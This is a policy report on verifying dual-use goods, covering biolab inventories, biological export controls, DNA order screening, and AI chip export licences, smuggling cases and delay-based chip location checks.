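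CBS News' *9,200 Uncounted Vials Found At Army Lab* reported the discovery of more than 9,200 vials that were not in the laboratory's records. The database listed about 70,000 items, so the surplus was 13%. Some of the vials contained the microbes that cause Ebola, plague and anthrax. Others held blood serum from patients of the Korean War era, which researchers still wanted for vaccine work. The laboratory destroyed about half the vials and added the useful ones to the database. None of the 70,000 listed items was missing, although three vials had disappeared the year before. Army investigators thought somebody had probably used them up without recording it.

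### Smallpox in a cardboard box

After the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, it recommended keeping the virus at only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. On 1 July 2014, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientist was clearing out a shared cold room on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus near Washington. The scientist found 12 cardboard boxes belonging to someone else on a shelf at the back. They contained 327 glass vials, six of them labelled as smallpox virus.

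The agency's review, FDA (2016), dates the vials to between about 1946 and 1964, so they were older than the building, which went up in 1968. The scientist had used the cold room since 1992 and remembered that it already had things in it then. The FDA had not made a complete inventory of its laboratories in 1980, when it should have looked for smallpox, or in 2003, when the select agent rules came in. No single person was responsible for the cold room.

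Tests confirmed that the six vials held smallpox virus, and the CDC destroyed them in February 2015 with WHO officials watching. An outside panel chaired by Bernard, a retired public health admiral, could not find out who had owned the boxes or how they got there. It saw no sign of malicious intent (*Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel*). The FDA searched all its storage areas, checked 670,000 vials and found two more cases of select agents stored improperly, though in secure places.

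For 34 years, the official account of where smallpox virus existed was wrong, apparently without anyone lying. If UN inspectors had found the same boxes in a cold room in Baghdad in 2002, few governments would have believed that nobody had lied. The American cases give some idea of how much disorder to expect at an honest laboratory. If a well-funded military institute can have 13% more vials than it has listed, an inspector who finds a similar surplus abroad learns very little about the laboratory's intentions.

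### Why the right number of vials proves little

A laboratory that fixed all of this would have a correct and complete list of its vials, but it could still have lost control of their contents. In one of the programme's own examples of normal practice, a scientist takes a concentrated vial from the freezer, uses a little of it to start several tubes of culture, and puts the vial back. The log shows the vial going out and coming back, and the count is unchanged. The new cultures are working stock, so they need no inventory entry. If the scientist diverted a trace of the material, the inventory would look the same.

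The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), published in the year of the Fort Detrick search, concluded that counting vials of living agents gives a false sense of security, because a trace is enough to regrow a culture. It recommended that laboratories count vials only when shipping material to another site, and otherwise record which agents they have, where these are, who has access and when, and how they intend to use them. It made an exception for toxins, because measuring their quantity does make sense.

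The committee was right about theft, but it probably went too far in calling the counts counter-productive, because counting is a good way to find forgotten vials. Searching every freezer at Fort Detrick turned up thousands of dangerous samples that nobody was looking after, and a similar search of the NIH campus in 1980 might have found the smallpox. The government has kept the counts, and revised the guidance in 2022 partly to strengthen accounting.

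Access controls also can't rule out theft by people who are allowed in. If the FBI was right about Ivins, the attacker was an anthrax researcher whose job gave him a reason to be in the laboratory. An entry log can narrow a list of suspects after an attack, but it can't distinguish overtime from theft unless somebody also knows what the person was supposed to be doing.

### Sending a fermenter abroad

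Export controls apply when listed material or equipment crosses a border. Governments coordinate their biological and chemical controls through the Australia Group, an informal forum that dates from 1985 and now has 42 participating states plus the European Union. Its members agree on guidelines and on common lists, which include pathogens, toxins and the equipment for producing them. Each member makes its own licensing decisions.

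A fermenter is on the list if it has a total internal volume of 20 litres or more and can grow microbes without releasing them into the air. Until 2002 the threshold was 100 litres. Lowering it brought in smaller equipment that a terrorist group might want, but also a great deal of ordinary laboratory equipment. The threshold applies to each tank separately, so an order for many small fermenters can add up to a large capacity even though none of them is on the list. End-use rules cover part of this gap because they can require a licence for unlisted goods.

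Members revise the lists as the technology changes. In December 2024 the United States implemented a new entry for automated peptide synthesisers, which build chains of amino acids. Curtin and colleagues explain that these machines can now make chains of more than 200 amino acids, while the protein toxins on the US control list average about 300. The entry covers machines that can work at a scale of one millimole or more, a measure of capacity like a fermenter's volume.

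Suppose that a company in a member state wants to sell a 500-litre fermenter to a vaccine maker outside the group. It sends its licensing authority the technical details, the name of the end user and a signed statement of the end use. The authority may also want an assurance from the buyer's government, or a promise not to re-export. Officials can then test different parts of this declaration at different stages:

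| | Before shipment | After shipment |
|---|---|---|
| What is it? | Compare the data sheet with the control list | Customs officers can open the crate |
| Who is buying? | Search company registers, sanctions lists and intelligence reports | Ask who now owns and runs the plant |
| Where is it going? | Check that the address exists and suits the equipment | Visit and read the serial number |
| What is it for? | Compare size and features with the buyer's products | Ask for production records, if the host allows it |

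Licensing officials have much more leverage before shipment, because they can refuse the licence until the buyer answers their questions. Once a fermenter is installed, they generally need the consent of the buyer's government even to look at it.

Proliferators have learned to produce convincing paperwork. *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items* (Brockmann and Héau, 2025) describes front companies that look legitimate, shipments through free ports where goods are hard to trace, and end-use certificates with the clause forbidding re-export removed. Iraq's false certificate for a fermenter is another example. In many countries, the licensing office, customs and the intelligence services also have trouble sharing information, so one office may accept a forged document while another holds evidence against it.

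Most trade gets less scrutiny than this. Under a general licence, an exporter can ship certain goods to certain countries without a separate application if it keeps records and reports its use of the licence. The United States goes further and requires no licence to export most Australia Group items to other members of the group. In December 2023 it extended this treatment to most listed pathogens. This lets officials spend more time on risky cases, but for everything else they rely on exporters to notice suspicious customers.

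### Equipment that makes data

In January 2025 BIS extended biological export controls to high-parameter flow cytometers, which pass cells through a beam of light and measure many features of each one, and to mass spectrometers specially designed to analyse whole proteins. Neither type of machine grows or sprays microbes. Hospitals and drug companies use equipment of this kind to study cancer and the immune system.

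BIS was concerned about the data the machines produce. Curtin and colleagues explain that it chose machines whose data is good enough to help develop AI and biological design tools, which a rival country might combine with other technology for military advantage. Exporters need a licence to ship the machines anywhere except a group of mostly allied countries. BIS's default is to refuse applications for China and other countries that are both a national security concern and under a US arms embargo, for Macau, and for heavily sanctioned states such as Iran. It judges other applications case by case. Some exports of the related technology need no licence if the recipient promises in writing not to pass it on to embargoed countries.

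BIS published this as an interim final rule, which took effect immediately while the agency was still taking comments, and it appears to have remained an interim rule since. It is not an Australia Group control, so the group does not require other countries that make such machines to match it.

An end-use statement is even less informative for these machines than for a fermenter. A hospital could truthfully declare that it will use a cytometer to study leukaemia, and later share the results with a military laboratory. An inspector would find the cytometer in the right room, with patients' samples in it.

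### Ordering DNA

Inventories and export lists work best when dangerous material comes from an existing stock. Laboratories can also order DNA from companies that build it chemically from a sequence the customer sends. Many of these companies screen orders by using software to compare the sequence with known genes from dangerous microbes and toxins, and by checking the customer's identity, institution and reason for ordering. An employee reviews any order that raises a concern and may refuse it or ask for more information.

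Either check would be weak without the other. A match is often innocent, because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order a gene from a dangerous bacterium, and harmless microbes share many genes with their dangerous relatives. Knowing the customer helps the company interpret a match, just as knowing the buyer helps a licensing officer interpret an order for a fermenter. But the company learns only what the customer says the DNA is for, and it cannot see how the DNA is used after delivery.

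Screening of DNA orders has similar published limits. Software is best at recognising what is already in its database. Companies differ in how carefully they screen, some do not screen at all, and each normally sees only its own orders. Benchtop machines that make DNA could also let laboratories do without an outside supplier, and so avoid screening unless the manufacturer builds it into the machine.

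Screening of synthetic DNA orders has been largely voluntary. In 2024 the White House issued a framework under which researchers with federal funding would have had to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders, starting in spring 2025. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new text. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory in the EU.

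### AI for classification, ledgers for certificates

Because officials and exporters handle so many transactions, one proposal is to have a language model classify goods. This is difficult because control lists are full of nested conditions and exceptions. For instance, a brochure might give a fermenter's working volume as 16 litres, when the list goes by total internal volume, which could be 22. In March 2026 Smith and colleagues reported that publicly available models often misclassified goods when given the law, the lists and a product description. The models flagged some harmless goods and missed some controlled ones.

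Models have improved quickly since then, so the error rate has probably fallen. Some organisations have avoided the problem by using software that asks the researcher or engineer a series of questions and sends doubtful cases to compliance staff. South Korea already uses an AI system to do the first classification of the many items that go into nuclear power plants. A licensing authority could also train a model on its past cases to spot applications that resemble earlier false ones, although the law may restrict its use of exporters' data. Brockmann and Héau warn that smugglers could use similar tools to find a description that passes screening. They want a human official to make the final decision.

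Even a perfect classifier would only identify the item, not the buyer's purpose. Software that searches company registers in many languages can do more, because it may find evidence against the buyer's statement. Finding none would be much weaker evidence that the statement is true, since a competent front company also keeps tidy records.

Another proposal is to put end-use certificates on a shared ledger, with the same kind of digital fingerprint that a laboratory could use to protect its records. The exporter, the buyer and the authorities along the route would each see the parts they needed. If a broker in a free port deleted the clause against re-export, the certificate would no longer match its fingerprint, and customs officers at the next stop could detect the change.

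As with laboratory records, the fingerprint would not expose a lie in the original document, such as the one in Iraq's certificate. Brockmann and Héau acknowledge this, but argue that checking identities before anyone joins the ledger would make false entries harder, and that a permanent record would help prosecutors. Progress has been slow, and many countries still accept paper certificates. Interest in ledgers for export control has faded while interest in AI has grown.

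A ledger would be more useful if the importing side made its own entries, because officials could then compare two accounts of the same delivery. The Stimson Center has helped to develop MATCH 2.0, a prototype for chemicals, to resolve mismatches between countries' declarations of their trade with each other. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to make those declarations, but the BWC has no equivalent requirement, so officials would have no pair of declarations to compare for fermenters.

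## Licences for exported AI chips and the diversion of chips

A company exporting a fermenter usually gives its government one signed statement of who will use the machine and for what. Since January 2026, a company that wants to sell advanced AI chips to China has had to give the US government nine certifications. Some concern the chip or the exporter's own sales, and the rest concern what the Chinese buyer will do.

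The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in 2022 and normally refused licences for China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies at about 20,900, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too fast to qualify.

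Only direct exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau qualify. BIS still presumes it will deny a licence for a resale to China through a third country or a sale to a Chinese-owned company elsewhere.

### The nine certifications

| What the exporter certifies or submits | Who knows the facts | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's specifications, and how many units US customers have received | Exporter | Laboratory tests, US customers' records |
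| The sale will not delay US orders or take factory capacity from US customers | Exporter and chip factory | Order books, production schedules |
| Sales to China and Macau are at most half of US sales | Exporter | Customs filings, US invoices |
| No military, intelligence or weapons use, and no barred party in the deal or with remote access | Buyer | Ownership records, military procurement notices, intelligence |
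| The buyer's know-your-customer procedures | Buyer | An audit of its customer files |
| A list of remote users from China, Russia and six other countries | Buyer | Billing and login records |
| If the buyer rents out the chips, it will not pass models trained on them to undisclosed users or let barred parties use them | Buyer | File-transfer logs |
| Physical security at the site | Buyer | A visit |
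| An independent laboratory will review every shipment | Laboratory | A second laboratory's tests |

American officials can check most of the sales figures at home. The volume cap, for instance, compares the total exported to China with the total shipped to American customers. BIS expresses the cap in TPP, but both totals are for the same model of chip, so it amounts to a limit on the number of chips. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could export up to 500,000 to China. The claim about factory capacity is harder to check because it depends on what the factory would otherwise have made. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's guide for exporters, recommends keeping production forecasts and capacity reports to support it.

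The exporter mostly passes on what the buyer says about its own conduct. BIS says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy" of relevant certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but names no methods. Morgan Lewis suggests asking the buyer to certify periodically that no barred user has had access. These certificates would be more recent than the original assurance but would still come from the buyer.

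BIS expected the policy to bring in about 100 more applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. An applicant might be able to fill in the form in that time, but could not find out who rents computing time in a Chinese data centre.

The promise about trained models comes closest to covering how the chips are used, but it is also the hardest to test, because the buyer's staff could send a barred customer a copy of a model without moving any chips. Inspectors would need the buyer's own logs to have any chance of detecting this.

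### What the laboratory measures

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the H200, so the chips have to pass through the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff, on their way to China.

The laboratory confirms that four measurements are no higher than the exporter declared: TPP, how fast the chip exchanges data with its memory, how fast it exchanges data with other chips, and the amount of memory in its package. It may test a representative sample that it chooses itself, and BIS sets no minimum sample size. If 1% of a batch of 10,000 chips were secretly a faster model, a sample of 100 would have about a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 about a 95% chance.

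These tests can establish that an exporter is shipping H200s and not a better chip. They measure only the chip's capacity, so they provide no information about its later use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the press release for the policy, describes the testing as verifying "performance and security", but the rule lists only performance measurements. The rule also does not require laboratories to record the serial numbers of the chips they handle. Those records would have given later inspectors a list that came from neither the seller nor the buyer.

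### Licences, sales and a stockpile in Hong Kong

By mid-July 2026, BIS had approved about $10 billion in H200 licences, but very few chips had shipped, according to an account of a congressional hearing by Legis1 (2026), a service that tracks Congress. Ten Chinese companies had American approval, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The Chinese government, which wants companies to use domestic chips, then restricted imports.

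Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that this figure covers the whole Hopper generation, which includes the H200, and that Nvidia did not report H200 sales separately. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". Kress did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

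Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* carries a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval to enter the mainland. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

These figures are hard to reconcile. $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs, so Nvidia cannot have booked most of the stockpile as sales in that quarter. It probably did not book them earlier either, since few chips had shipped by July. Perhaps the buyers had not yet paid, or the reported count was wrong. If all 600,000 were exported under the January policy, the volume cap would mean that American customers had received at least 1.2 million H200s. BIS can check this against licence files and customs records that outsiders do not have.

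So far, Chinese import policy seems to have limited this trade more than the American conditions have. Chinese data centres have so few licensed chips that buyers have had little opportunity to break their promises.

### The $2.5 billion server case

Smugglers don't apply for licences, so the main evidence about false declarations comes from criminal cases. In the largest case, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to send servers containing advanced Nvidia chips to China. The three were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker.

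Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. The allegations against both remain unproven despite Sun's plea. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says the three deceived it.

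The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and declared itself the end user, while the real customers were in China. The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the company bought. The department gives a figure for diverted servers only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China.

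As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment, reports that Chang allegedly helped to produce false leases suggesting that the customer had enough data-centre space for its purchases, and allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. When the company's auditors visited in August 2025, the customer's warehouse allegedly held non-working replicas in place of servers that had already gone to China. Some of the replicas were allegedly put out again for a Commerce Department inspection that December, and Sun is accused of making false statements to the officer there.

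The Justice Department has not said what first led investigators to the scheme, or whether the December inspection raised the officer's suspicions. It cites encrypted messages between the participants and camera footage of Sun preparing the replicas, evidence that an officer on an ordinary inspection would not have.

As this case shows, an inspector can count the right number of correctly labelled objects and still be wrong about where the chips are. Nuclear inspectors know the same trick from dummy fuel assemblies, which they can detect by measuring radiation. For servers, inspectors could switch on a random sample and read the chips' identity numbers electronically. This takes longer than reading labels, and if the servers are still in their boxes, inspectors must unpack them and find a suitable power supply.

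The leases would have been easier to check. In another case, described below, 750 servers cost about $170 million, or roughly $227,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 11,000 servers. A server with eight such chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so 11,000 would draw about 110 megawatts, before cooling. Few buildings in Southeast Asia have that much power available, and a landlord or electricity company could quickly say whether this customer had it. The estimate is rough because newer servers cost more and draw more power. The calculation is similar to UNSCOM's for Iraq's growth medium.

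### Two smaller cases

In the other case, prosecutors in Georgia charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English in March 2026 with conspiring to send servers to China through Thailand. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, English ordered the 750 servers in October 2023 on behalf of a Thai company and signed a certificate stating that they were not going to China. All three are presumed innocent.

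The seller did not rely on the certificate. During a compliance review, English asked the seller to copy Zheng and Kelly into the emails. It replied that Zheng's company was based in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the list. The chip maker then tried to verify the Thai end user and could not. The sale fell through, although English had already paid more than $20 million. A second order, of 500 servers for a different Thai company, came with another signed certificate and also fell through.

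In both orders, ordinary commercial checks apparently did more than the declaration. The signed certificates still had some value because they gave prosecutors a specific statement to call false.

The third case ended in guilty pleas in October 2025, when Alan Hao Hsu and Hsu's Texas company, Hao Global, admitted smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips over about seven months. KEDT (2025), a Texas public broadcaster, reported that the US attorney called Hao Global a shell company with virtually no assets, funded by more than $50 million in transfers that led back to China. A supplier looking at the company's accounts should have questioned how it could pay for the chips.

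### How many chips reach China

Court papers can provide a rough minimum for the number of chips diverted. At $227,000 a server and eight chips per server, the $510 million in the New York case comes to about 18,000 chips. Hsu's $160 million might be another 5,000, at an assumed price of $30,000 each. This total of about 23,000 rests mostly on allegations, includes some chips that Hsu failed to export, and leaves out everyone who has not been caught. If all $2.5 billion of servers in the New York case went to China, that case would account for about 88,000 chips.

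In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had no direct count and relied on indirect evidence, such as press reports about smuggling networks. A figure near the middle is plausible, but the estimate is too uncertain to show whether smuggling rose or fell from one year to the next.

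Researchers have recently looked for evidence of chip use in the models themselves. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a report that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The patterns suggest that the developers trained the models on Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. Such evidence of use is rare and does not depend on the developer's own account. But it does not show how many chips the developer used or where they were. A Chinese company could have rented Blackwell chips in a foreign data centre, a practice that BIS moved to restrict only in November 2026.

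### 1,840 checks a year

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends officials to inspect exported goods and their buyers in end-use checks. Its *Annual Report to Congress* lists 1,840 of these checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year. Only 54 took place before BIS decided on a licence. The other 1,786 were post-shipment verifications, carried out when BIS could no longer refuse the sale.

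These checks cover every kind of controlled product, from aircraft parts to laboratory equipment. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, and some of the goods it checks never needed a licence. Officers stationed at embassies carried out about 88% of the checks. According to an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026), there were only 11 such officers in 2025, which would mean nearly 150 checks each, or about three a week. By July 2026 BIS had 25 enforcement officials abroad.

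| | 2026 fiscal year | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), the official who runs BIS, told Congress that enforcement staff were "overburdened", with more leads than they could handle, and that the whole agency was requesting $450 million. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS's funding had already roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, while the number of funded positions rose from 403 to 585.

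Critics doubt that money is the only problem. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, complained that BIS had added no company to its trade blacklist since October 2025 and that licence applications took an average of 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. BIS says in its annual report that the average was already 60 days in 2024 and that a government shutdown slowed its work in 2025.

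Even an agency of this size should be able to count chips at licensed sites, because large buyers keep so many in one place. If the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong ended up in data centres of 10,000 chips each, BIS could visit every data centre with 60 checks, about 3% of its present total. But it would need China's cooperation. The Lokmat Times reported that a BIS official named Peters, speaking at a congressional hearing, had "not yet seen evidence" that China was blocking requests for long periods.

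Finding chips is harder in countries where the first sale may not require a licence. In the Georgia case, the alleged buyers signed a certificate instead of applying to BIS, so officials had no application to examine. BIS can visit a warehouse only if it knows which one, and the New York case shows what inspectors may find there. Location reporting built into the chips could replace some of this work, and the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, aims to introduce it.

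Kessler also argues that heavier penalties change behaviour. BIS reports that civil and criminal penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Larger penalties may well make established companies more careful, since they have assets to lose and expect to stay in business. They should have much less effect on a shell company, whose owners can abandon it after a few shipments.

### Checking the buyer's story

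Avellar proposes that exporters compare declared uses with customers' known business. They could start within about a year, without many more government staff. A mismatch would be a reason to investigate before shipping, though it would not prove a violation.

Hao Global would probably have failed this test, because a company with virtually no assets has no obvious use for $160 million worth of AI chips. But an honest start-up that rents out computing power may also be only a year old and funded by foreign investors. Exporters who refused every such company would lose legitimate customers. A polished website and a business plan would not be enough proof, since a well-prepared front company would have them too.

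Comparing a buyer's declared use with its records is least informative for the buyers that BIS has approved. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have large civilian businesses that use AI chips, so almost any commercial use they declare will match their records. The records would look the same if one of them later rented some of the chips to a military laboratory.

Avellar suggests that cloud providers could make similar comparisons for the customers who rent their chips. A provider is better placed than an exporter because it still controls the hardware and can end a customer's access. But if a Chinese buyer rents out its H200s, the comparison would be made by the same company whose promises BIS wants to verify.

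Exporters also have a financial reason to believe their customers, and the alleged conduct of Super Micro's executives is an extreme example of the risk. BIS could accredit independent auditors to carry out these checks. Avellar lists this option and another paper from the same institute develops it in detail, but no such system exists yet. Auditors could inspect high-risk sites in person and others by live video, telling the person holding the camera where to go. Avellar warns that video is easier to fake than a visit, for example with AI-generated footage.

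BIS's existing rules for the laboratories that test H200s offer a model for keeping auditors independent. A laboratory must have no stake in the buyer or exporter, and BIS can revoke its qualification at any time. But the exporter still chooses and pays the laboratory. That may be acceptable for measuring a chip's speed, since another laboratory can repeat the measurement. An auditor has more room for leniency because the job is to judge whether a customer's account is believable. If the indictment is right about the "friendly" auditor, BIS would do better to assign auditors itself, or select them at random, than to let exporters choose them.

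## Checking where an AI chip is

A replica server can fool an inspector who reads labels, but it lacks the secret cryptographic key that each of Nvidia's recent AI chips uses to sign messages. The location check that researchers most often propose uses this key and a clock. A trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns the signature. The server then checks which chip signed and how long the reply took. The number is different every time, so the owner cannot record replies in advance.

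### Turning delay into distance

No signal can outrun light, so a quick reply must come from nearby. If the chip is at distance d, the signal covers at least 2d on its way there and back. Moving at speed v for a round-trip time t, it can cover at most vt. So 2d ≤ vt, and

d ≤ vt / 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If a reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 km from the server, because the signal has to travel there and back. Network detours and the time the chip spends signing both delay the reply, so the chip may be closer than the calculated limit but cannot be farther away.

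Suppose a company declares that a chip is in Singapore, and officials suspect that it is in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A signal from a server in Singapore needs at least 26 milliseconds to reach Shenzhen and return. If the chip's signed reply arrives in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km of the server, which rules out Shenzhen but not Kuala Lumpur. If the reply arrives in 30 milliseconds, the limit is 3,000 km, and the chip could be in any of the three cities.

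Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, call reply times one-sided evidence, because a chip's owner can delay a reply but cannot send it early. A quick reply to a server near the declared location supports the declaration, and a quick reply to a server far from it disproves the declaration. For example, a chip that answered a server in Shenzhen within 5 milliseconds could not be in Singapore. A slow reply is inconclusive, because it might come from a smuggler or from an honest company with a poor connection. Internet traffic also often takes indirect routes. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km.

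Regulators also have to choose v, the assumed signal speed. Radio and satellite links carry signals at close to 300,000 km per second, the speed of light in a vacuum, so a round trip to Shenzhen could take as little as 17 milliseconds. No signal can beat a limit based on the speed of light, but IAPS expects that chips in their declared locations would then often fail to get confirmation, perhaps more than half the time. Placing more servers near the chips would help, since a chip 50 km from a server can reply with time to spare. Near some borders, the servers would have to be very close to the chips. Gdansk in Poland, for example, is only about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, a round trip of one millisecond in fibre.

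GPS would locate a chip far more precisely, to within a few metres. But one research team built a device for about $200 that fakes GPS signals, and the real signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre.

### The key, the servers and the network

The method assumes that only the declared chip can produce its signature. If an owner extracted the key, a cheap computer in Singapore could sign replies for a chip in Shenzhen, and they would arrive as quickly as if the chip were in Singapore. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design the part of the chip that holds the key to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical possession of it. Such an attacker might read the key with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope. A small reseller is unlikely to have the necessary expertise and equipment, but a government laboratory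 could well have both.

Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes different parts of the chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they win serves as a fingerprint. In tests totalling 480 runs on 24 H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. But each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and 1% of that is 29 milliseconds, longer than the minimum round trip from Singapore to Shenzhen. An owner who sped the program up by 1% could therefore hide the whole distance. Tee and Happel acknowledge the general risk and say the method needs more work before anyone relies on it.

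The servers have to be in the right place and report accurate travel times. Avellar warns that an attacker who controls a landmark server can invent the times. Avellar also lists dark fibre, cable that a customer leases for its own traffic, as a way to make a chip seem closer than it is. Light travels no faster in such a cable than in other ordinary fibre, so dark fibre would not get a reply from Shenzhen to Singapore in under 26 milliseconds. But it would help a smuggler if regulators based their limit on normal internet speeds and accepted, for example, any reply within 40 milliseconds.

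### Chips that cannot answer

A chip needs power and a network connection to answer a challenge, so it cannot reply from a crate, a warehouse shelf or a data centre with no internet link. A broken chip cannot reply either. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, about 450 chips in a fleet of 100,000 would stop answering each year for innocent reasons.

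This gap matters because smugglers tend to act before anyone installs the chips. Erich Grunewald, Avellar's co-author, told Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that a shell company or distributor in a third country, such as Malaysia, usually imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them on to China. The delay check would not detect this while the chips were in transit. Officials would notice only later, and only if they had a register of chips and a date by which each should have responded. If 10,000 chips went to Malaysia and none had sent a signed response six months later, officials would have good reason to visit the buyer.

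To follow chips in transit, American agencies have secretly put tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to Outlook Business' *US Embeds Location Trackers in AI Chip Shipments to Curb Illegal Diversions*. Trackers were found in Dell and Super Micro shipments. Smugglers now know about the trackers and can search the boxes for them.

### Field tests and Nvidia's tool

The best published measurements come from Alpay and Alpay, who rented GPUs and tested whether they were where the provider said. In one attempt, they measured delays from a rented machine to 30 fixed points on the internet. The tightest distance limit they got from these delays was 3,168 km, which is too loose to tell Singapore from Shenzhen. The test accepted Reykjavik as well as the declared site in Sofia.

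They did much better by measuring in the other direction, with RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices around the world. For a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, 169 devices responded. The researchers discarded one because it reported a time that was impossible for its registered position. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of the declared data centre. For an older V100, whose nearest device was farther away, the figure was 270 km. For both chips, the results excluded all 11 false locations the researchers tried.

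These tests show that ordinary internet connections can be used to locate a computer with useful precision where there are enough measuring points. They provide little evidence about how well the method detects cheating, because as far as anyone knows the providers were honest. The researchers also timed replies from the host computer's network port, without a signature from the chip, so they located the computer's connection rather than the chip itself. Others have built a rudimentary version of the signed check for Nvidia's H100.

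Some companies already track chips they control. Google tracks its own AI chips, two people with knowledge of its operations told Reuters in 2025. In December 2025, Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence, a tool for its customers. Customers install a program on their servers that sends readings to an Nvidia cloud service. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported before the release that Nvidia would estimate a chip's location from communication delays to Nvidia's own servers. The tool works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but only the last two get cryptographic proof that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). This excludes the H100 and H200, which are Hopper chips.

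Nvidia's monitoring software was optional at first. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, concluded that it was unlikely to stop smuggling because an operator with something to hide could decline to use it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The requirement covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about a sixth of the number of H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia has not said when it takes effect and has disclosed no penalties for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

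### Counting chips by other means

The alternatives to the delay check mostly involve someone looking at the chips.

| Method | What a good result establishes | Works on chips that are switched off? | How an owner might cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed reply and delay | This chip is within a certain distance now | No | Extract the key |
| On-site count | Equipment with these serial numbers is here today | Yes | Replicas, forged labels, borrowed chips |
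| Live video | The same, with less certainty | Yes | Replicas, AI-generated footage |
| Request to return a chip | The owner could deliver this chip within a day or two | Yes | Replica, swapped serial number |
| Company attestation | A named person vouches for the location | Yes | Lie |

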